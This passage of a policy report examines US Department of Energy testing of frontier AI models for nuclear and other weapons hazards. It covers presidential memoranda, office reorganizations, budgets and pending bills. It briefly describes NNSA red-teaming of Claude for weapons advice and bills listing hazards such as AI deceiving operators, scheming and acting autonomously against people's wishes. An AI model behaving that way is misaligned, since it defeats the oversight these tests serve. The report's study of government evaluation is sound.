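Three days later, Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" and replaced it with NSPM-11. The public text of NSPM-11 does not contain the words "nuclear", "radiological", "chemical" or "biological". The table compares the instructions in the two memoranda.

| Subject | NSM-25, October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 (public text) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological danger | DOE tests frontier models, mainly through NNSA | No mention |
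| Chemical and biological danger | DOE helps plan classified tests and sets up a pilot project | No mention |
| Red-teaming | Experts question models to find dangerous abilities | DOE and others may hold exercises with companies to help secure their technology |
| Facilities | Computers for classified and unclassified hazard tests | An "AI test range" for national security uses |
| Testing methods | DOE writes automated nuclear evaluations and keeps them up to date | The Defense Department, through NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence write standard methods |
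| Commerce Department | Its AI Safety Institute is the main contact for companies | Not among the officials Trump addressed |
| Results | DOE sends the president a yearly assessment | No equivalent |

Three items in the right-hand column sound like the old duty. The test range is the closest in name, and a White House roadmap on computing should include one if money is available. The armed forces use test ranges to find out whether a missile works before they rely on it, and an AI test range would presumably do the same for software. Analysts might use it to check whether a model can summarize intercepted messages accurately. They could also use it to check whether a model has dangerous knowledge, but Trump didn't ask for such tests.

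The red-teaming also has a different purpose. Trump told DOE, the Defense Department, the Director of National Intelligence and NSA to form partnerships that help companies protect their technology, including from "malicious distillation attacks". Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which lets a competitor cheaply copy some of the original model's abilities. A red team in these partnerships might try to steal or copy the model, whereas NNSA's testers were trying to get weapons advice out of Claude. The partnerships are only for "willing" companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*.

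The standard testing methods might not cover misuse either. The memorandum defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. A model that gave good bomb-making instructions to everyone who asked could still count as secure under this definition, provided nobody had stolen it, tampered with it or knocked it offline.

The new memorandum may have made it easier for NNSA to keep testing Anthropic's models. Trump told agencies to end national security contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policy, including its requirement that no company be able to switch off or alter a system the armed forces depend on. But agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, and the White House text lists "test and evaluation arrangements" among the possible grounds, which would suit NNSA's red-teaming well. Agencies must report each exception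 to two White House advisers within 30 days, but not to the public, so it is unclear whether DOE has granted one.

Other critics worried about how the government would use AI. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses Trump of speeding up AI adoption while supporting constitutional rights only in words.

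### The documents due in September and October

Trump asked for a classified annex to NSPM-11 within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. The computing roadmap, with its test range, was due the same day. Small Wars Journal's summary (2026) lists 120 days for the roadmap, but the memorandum sets a 90-day deadline. DOE's partnerships with companies and the standard testing methods were due on October 3.

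None of these seems to have appeared in public by early December, and there seem to be no news reports that officials finished them. This is only weak evidence that they are unfinished, because the annex is secret, the partnerships could be confidential, and officials have to publish the testing methods only "where appropriate". The roadmap's absence is a little more surprising, since an administration proud of its computing plans might want to announce it.

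The annex could plausibly contain a new instruction for NNSA to test models for nuclear danger, because Trump wanted it to cover "sensitive national security issues" and few subjects are more sensitive. But Biden had assigned the same work in a public document without revealing secrets, so Trump had no obvious need to hide the assignment. He may have put it in the annex, decided that NNSA could continue without a new instruction, or not thought it important.

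### What happened to the offices?

The rescission in January 2025 did not immediately end the Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, which DOE had set up to comply with the 2023 order. The office lasted another ten months, until DOE announced its reorganization on November 20.

Accounts differed on whether the new Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps was the old office renamed. The American Nuclear Society's *The DOE reorganization’s impact on nuclear* simply listed the old office as gone, while Latitude Media's *The Department of Energy is reorganizing* suggested that several new science offices built on the old office's work. FedScoop's *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices* reported that DOE did not answer when a reporter asked what the new offices would do.

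The former office was responsible for coordinating AI work across all 17 laboratories. The Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum now coordinates the department's work on developing advanced supercomputers and AI, while the "roadmaps" office, judging by its name, writes plans. Neither has a publicly stated duty to test models developed by others, and it is hard to say which DOE official is in charge of hazard testing across all the laboratories.

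The specialists' offices, at NNSA and CESER, did much better. CESER's director at the time, Alex Fitzsimmons, was also the acting under secretary in charge of the department's energy offices, so the grid testbeds had a senior sponsor. The damage elsewhere was considerable. FAS's *New DOE Re-Organization Raises Uncertainty for American Science, Energy Innovation, and Affordability* counted eight important offices that DOE had dismantled. Nobody has published figures on how many of the federal staff who left during 2025 worked on AI testing. Most of the testers probably work for the laboratories' contractors, so the federal departures may have affected them less than they affected the people who supervise and fund them.

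### How DOE describes the work now

In October, nine months after the rescission, Trump's officials issued the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), which lists red-teaming as a recent achievement. According to the strategy, NNSA developed the ability to learn how a model might help a country or a non-state group build or improve "a nascent nuclear weapon capability". This matches the nuclear and nonproliferation part of section 4.1(b) almost exactly.

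The strategy also says that DOE is developing its own AI models for nonproliferation work. These models can handle several kinds of data, and DOE considers them "critical for assessing nuclear-related risks of external proprietary models". The strategy doesn't explain how one model would help assess another. The in-house model would probably run on a secure computer and grade thousands of the outside model's answers, so that human experts only have to check the doubtful ones. If so, NNSA has been working on the kind of automated evaluation that NSM-25 called for.

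The strategy also describes CESER's testbed at Livermore as already testing models for the grid, six months before its public launch as Mjölnir. The strategy's examples of national security work don't include testing for chemical or biological danger. Most of its other references to testing concern whether DOE's own AI is reliable. For example, it describes the testbeds at seven facilities as a strength in developing AI.

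DOE's current web page on AI is harder to interpret. The department now calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, as Trump ordered in September 2026. Under the heading "Responsible SI", DOE says it is developing adversarial testing of models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for cyber threats to the grid. It also says it is building testbeds where developers can safely try out new tools, hardware and algorithms.

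This claim is broader than the one in the strategy and covers nearly everything in section 4.1(b). But the passage looks like old text in which someone replaced "AI" with "SI" and missed a few instances, including "AI testbeds". Its list of tasks, which includes privacy-enhancing technologies, closely follows the 2023 order. It also refers to "National Security Memoranda", Biden's name for his directives, whereas Trump's are called national security presidential memoranda. The page gives no date, names no tool or laboratory for the tests, and uses the present tense for work that DOE may have started or stopped years ago.

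The page is still some evidence that DOE is at least not embarrassed by the work. Whoever updated other parts of it with Trump's energy projects kept the paragraph on testing for weapons threats, when deleting it would have been easy.

### Continuity, or a change of purpose?

One reading is that the work has continued under new names. NNSA red-teamed models while the 2023 order was in force and kept doing so after Trump revoked it. Livermore's grid testbed grew under Trump, even though he had revoked the duty to build such testbeds. The AI Safety Institute has been renamed twice and still tests models. On this view, DOE's specialists do what the law and their expertise equip them to do, and each president describes that work differently.

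The other reading is that the purpose has changed. Biden's instructions to DOE included finding out what an outsider could do with a dangerous model. Trump's instructions are to speed up discovery and weapons building and to protect American models from theft. DOE has deadlines and a yearly report for the Genesis Mission, but it no longer has deadlines, a yearly report or any public instruction for hazard testing. When money or computing time is short, officials will tend to favour the project that the president has asked about.

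The first reading fits the laboratories better, and the second fits the White House. The two readings would imply different choices if NNSA had to choose between testing a new commercial model for danger and using it to design weapons. In October 2025, when the strategy praised the red team, NSM-25 still required NNSA to do that work. Anthropic was still describing its partnership with NNSA in February 2026. Since NSM-25 ended in June 2026, there has been no dated public evidence that NNSA has tested anyone's model for nuclear danger.

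## Who pays, and has Congress written the duty into law?

Executive Order 14110 provided no money, and Congress never seems to have given the Department of Energy a separate budget line for testing AI models that others build. Congress has paid for some of the testing within larger programmes, mostly at the National Nuclear Security Administration, and that funding continued after Trump rescinded the order. Members of Congress have introduced several bills that would make some version of the duty law, but none has passed.

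### What DOE asked for and received

NNSA's experts began red-teaming Claude in April 2024. That month, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm and NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby defended a $25 billion NNSA request for fiscal year 2025. In their written statement to senators, Granholm and Hruby (2024) described AI as a tool that would "increase our efficiency and innovation".

DOE hoped for much more money for Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), the programme that Fu promoted to the Senate that September. Senator Manchin's bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately. The Senate's appropriators voiced support for FASST but recommended a new $100 million line for AI and machine learning, according to the Computing Research Association (2024). DOE's later table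 of its AI funding for fiscal year 2025 lists neither FASST nor a $100 million AI line.

The first budget request under Trump has more information about testing. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), published five months after Trump rescinded the order, lists among NNSA's priorities keeping experts who can make "timely evaluations" of the nuclear and radiological knowledge in frontier models. DOE repeated the priority word for word in its fiscal year 2027 request. Trump's officials therefore asked Congress twice to pay for the nuclear part of section 4.1(b), without mentioning the order.

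The work belongs to NNSA's Nuclear Threat Science programme, which also studies home-made nuclear devices and lost or stolen foreign weapons. The programme received $148.0 million in each of fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and DOE has requested $200.1 million for 2027, a 35% rise, according to its *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. DOE describes the programme as NNSA's lead for understanding how AI is changing the threat from weapons of mass destruction. But the programme also pays for experiments on explosives and nuclear materials and for risk assessments of new reactors, and DOE does not give a separate figure for the AI work.

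A table of AI spending across the Department of Energy narrows the range. The 2027 figures are requests, which Congress can change.

| AI spending, in millions of dollars | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA: nonproliferation and counterterrorism | 47.9 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| NNSA: nuclear weapons | 118.3 | 219.8 | 161.6 |
| CESER: energy security, including the grid testbeds | 33.5 | 25.5 | 17.8 |
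| Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum | 0 | 0 | 1,200.0 |
| All of DOE, including offices not shown | 769.0 | 888.9 | 1,969.0 |

DOE's 2027 AI request includes $52.4 million for nonproliferation and counterterrorism, which covers both NNSA's hazard tests and software for detecting other countries' weapons programmes. The tests would therefore get less than $52.4 million, or under 3% of the AI request. That line would grow by $0.9 million, while the Nuclear Threat Science budget would grow by $52.1 million. Unless DOE plans to cut the detection software, very little of that $52.1 million can be for AI.

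DOE wants to use the money to apply a "repeatable evaluation and reporting framework" to judge how much AI might help a hostile country or group with nuclear weapons. NSM-25, Biden's national security memorandum, had called for roughly this kind of test. The wording suggests that NNSA already has a method it can reuse on new models, though DOE does not describe the method or say how many models NNSA has tested with it.

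By contrast, AI funding for CESER, DOE's office for threats to the energy supply, would fall by 47% between 2025 and 2027. DOE says funding for AI-FORTS, the programme that includes the grid testbeds, is "slightly" lower. Both can be true if CESER is making most of the cuts in its other AI projects. DOE still plans to invest in the testbed and to do more against hostile uses of AI.

In July 2025 Congress also gave NNSA $115 million outside the yearly budget for "accelerating nuclear national security missions through artificial intelligence", according to AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20008* (2025). NNSA has until September 2029 to spend it. The money could cover testing a chatbot's knowledge of bombs, but most of it probably pays for using AI rather than testing it, because the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists it under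 nuclear weapons.

In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress later limited NNSA's funds for AI research, programmes and computers to supporting its nuclear security missions, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*. NNSA's laboratories may still help agencies outside DOE with AI for national security if those agencies pay the full cost and this does not harm the nuclear work.

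The restriction protects nuclear testing but could discourage the other work section 4.1(b) required. If Commerce wanted Livermore's chemists to spend three months judging a model's answers about nerve agents, it might now have to pay for their time and computers, despite the 2024 agreement that each department covers its own costs. Lawyers could argue that the restriction does not cover this work because judging a model's answers is not AI research or development, but a cautious laboratory manager would probably still want payment first.

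### The Technology Modernization Fund award

In December 2025 NNSA began a project with $28.372 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government-wide fund for replacing outdated computer systems. The fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes the three pieces of work the money is for. The first would use machine learning to map wildfires near nuclear sites and elsewhere. The second would move a tool for assessing radiation emergencies from desktop computers to the cloud. The third is computing infrastructure on which NNSA could quickly build, deploy and "rigorously test" AI models for nuclear security.

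The fund's page does not give the AI share. An equal split would be about $9.5 million, but wildfire mapping and cloud software may cost much more or less than AI infrastructure. Some of the AI money will go to models that NNSA builds for itself.

By April 2026 NNSA had committed $7,788,750, or 27% of the award. The fund reported no delays or cost overruns.

According to the fund's description, the reason for the award is that NNSA's limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". This suggests that NNSA still could not routinely test models quickly, nearly two years after it started testing Claude. It does not prove that NNSA missed NSM-25's April 2025 deadline for a first evaluation, because an agency seeking money has a reason to stress what it lacks.

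### Three bills that would give DOE the job

The first bill, Manchin's *Department of Energy AI Act*, cited section 4.1(b). It would have required DOE to run a programme to evaluate and reduce AI risks, starting with a list of dangerous abilities. The list repeated the order's six hazards almost exactly and added several more, including generating classified information, writing malware, deceiving a human operator and acting autonomously against people's wishes. DOE would have had to report to Congress each year on its progress, findings and spending.

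The bill is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). Its House counterpart, H.R. 9671, lapsed with the same Congress, as did the TEST AI Act, which would have had NIST work with DOE's laboratories on testbeds.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a much stronger bill in September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require developers of the largest models to take part in a DOE testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, introduced the third bill, the AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment (ATOMIC) Act, on July 27, 2026. It covers only nuclear danger and would give the work to NNSA.

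| | Department of Energy AI Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act | ATOMIC Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What DOE would test | The order's six hazards, plus malware, deception, autonomy and others | Loss of control, scheming, use as a weapon, threats to infrastructure, harm to civil liberties and jobs | Help with nuclear weapons or material, disclosure of Restricted Data, loss of control of nuclear systems |
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes, above 10²⁶ training operations | Yes, if they have invested $2 billion in AI over five years |
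| Penalty | None | At least $1 million a day | None reported |
| Duration | Funding for five years | Seven years, unless renewed | Seven years |
| Latest known status | Defunct | In a Senate committee, with no action by June 2026 | In a House committee since July 2026 |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let a developer release a model as long as the developer takes part in the programme and supplies what DOE asks for. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a stricter rule, under which a model could not go on sale until it met the bill's safety criteria, but the bill's text sets no safety standard that a model must pass. If DOE found that a model gave excellent advice on attacking a dam, the developer would receive a formal report but could still release the model.

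The fine also might not deter a developer that spends billions of dollars a year. At the minimum of $1 million a day, refusing to cooperate for a year would cost the developer $365 million, though a court could set the fine higher.

DOE would have 90 days to set up the programme and 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which it would update every year. The bill would also have DOE propose ways to manage "artificial superintelligence", meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks and might escape their control. The bill lists nationalization as one option. The words "nuclear", "chemical" and "biological" do not appear in the bill, although DOE's knowledge of nuclear weapons is the best reason for giving it the job.

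### The ATOMIC Act's threshold

The sponsors of the ATOMIC Act meant it to cover only the biggest companies. According to the announcement *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act applies only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News (2026) reports that it also covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that spent $1.5 billion and trained a model that large would be exempt under the announcement but covered under the newspaper's account.

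Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, so increasingly capable models would fall below a threshold set at a fixed number of operations. A $2 billion spending threshold would still cover the big companies, but it would miss a small firm that cheaply adapts a powerful open-weight model.

Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio told the newspaper that testing the big companies would in effect test the smaller ones too, because many of them, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, train on the larger models' answers. This is only partly right, because a model trained on another's answers may pick up its knowledge without its refusals. A good result for the original would therefore be weak evidence of how the copy behaves. This problem is less serious for models with published weights, which NNSA can download without anyone's permission.

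The bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" covers not only dangerous advice but also generating Restricted Data, a terrorist group or foreign adversary breaking into a nuclear system, and AI "scheming" that involves weapons or stockpiles. DOE would report to Congress within a year, recommend whether more laws are needed, and send an update every year after that. Neither the sponsors' announcement nor the newspaper mentions a penalty for a company that refuses to provide access, so it is unclear how DOE would make a company cooperate.

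The House Science Committee received the bill just before the August recess, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026). There seem to be no reports of a hearing or vote since.

### Bills that would send the work elsewhere

The broader AI bills of 2026 mostly rely on the Commerce Department or private auditors. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). It would establish Commerce's testing centre in law, so a Commerce Secretary could no longer redesign it alone. The Energy Secretary would be only one of the officials Commerce had to consult when setting it up.

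One of the centre's proposed duties is to examine safeguards against using AI for "chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, and energy-security threats or hazards". The wording closely resembles section 4.1(b), but the draft gives the job to Commerce rather than DOE. A separate part of the draft covers coordinating testbeds among agencies, where DOE's laboratories would be natural partners.

Under Obernolte and Trahan's later FRONTIER Act, licensed private organizations would assess the largest developers' safety practices. The House Science Committee (2026) published another proposal in June, a substitute text for H.R. 9363. It would let Commerce's centre make voluntary agreements with companies for classified or unclassified evaluations, including evaluations for nuclear threats. The centre would presumably still need NNSA's experts for the nuclear evaluations.

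House members again chose a department other than DOE when they proposed emergency powers over AI. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would let Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. There also seem to be no reports of a DOE testing duty in the defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, which would be a likely place for one because Congress passes such a bill every year.

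### Should companies have to submit to testing at DOE?

Hawley and Blumenthal argue that the risks of AI "continue to grow unchecked and underreported" (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). Under a voluntary system, a developer can decline to share an alarming model, and the government may never learn of its dangers. Maloy argues more narrowly that the national laboratories already employ the world's leading nuclear security experts, so Congress should use them to find problems before a crisis. The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, has endorsed her bill.

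A statute would also bind the government, which may matter as much as binding the companies. If the ATOMIC Act had been in force when Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, NNSA would still have had a legal duty to run its testing programme for the largest developers, regardless of his view of Anthropic.

The trade blog Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objected that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would in effect let DOE regulate developers without formal regulatory power, because it could demand information from them under threat of a fine. The blog expected active regulation to follow. The bill's text supports that prediction, since DOE would have to recommend licensing requirements to Congress. People who want AI licensing would see this as a good reason to pass the bill.

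The Trump administration, which kept its own cyber testing scheme voluntary, is a more powerful obstacle. Trump does not seem to have taken a public position on the ATOMIC Act. His officials might find it easier to accept because it doesn't let DOE block a model. When Deseret News asked whether the bill could slow innovation, Caprio said the bill was only research and that lawmakers would discuss restrictions later.

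Compulsory testing also carries a security risk. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, DOE could collect the weights of every leading American model, and a thief who got into its computers might steal several at once. The department has long guarded secrets, but it would have to protect these weights on machines where testers also use them. DOE could reduce the risk by testing some models on the developers' own computers, at least when the test questions aren't classified.

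The two bills that would make testing compulsory suit DOE to very different degrees. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the weapons laboratories assess whether a model will erode civil liberties or harm the labour market, which they have no special ability to judge. The case for compulsory testing at DOE is strong for nuclear danger, because no one else can lawfully check a model's answers against Restricted Data and a single uncooperative developer could leave a serious gap.

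Money would remain a problem even if Congress passed either bill. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides no new funding, as Chemical Facility Security News pointed out. If ten companies each released four large models a year, and NNSA spent its entire 2027 request for AI in nonproliferation and counterterrorism on testing them, it would have $1.3 million per model and nothing left for detecting foreign weapons programmes. That money would also have to cover tests for scheming and for risks to infrastructure and jobs. DOE would have a legal duty and a deadline, but it might be able to examine each model only briefly.
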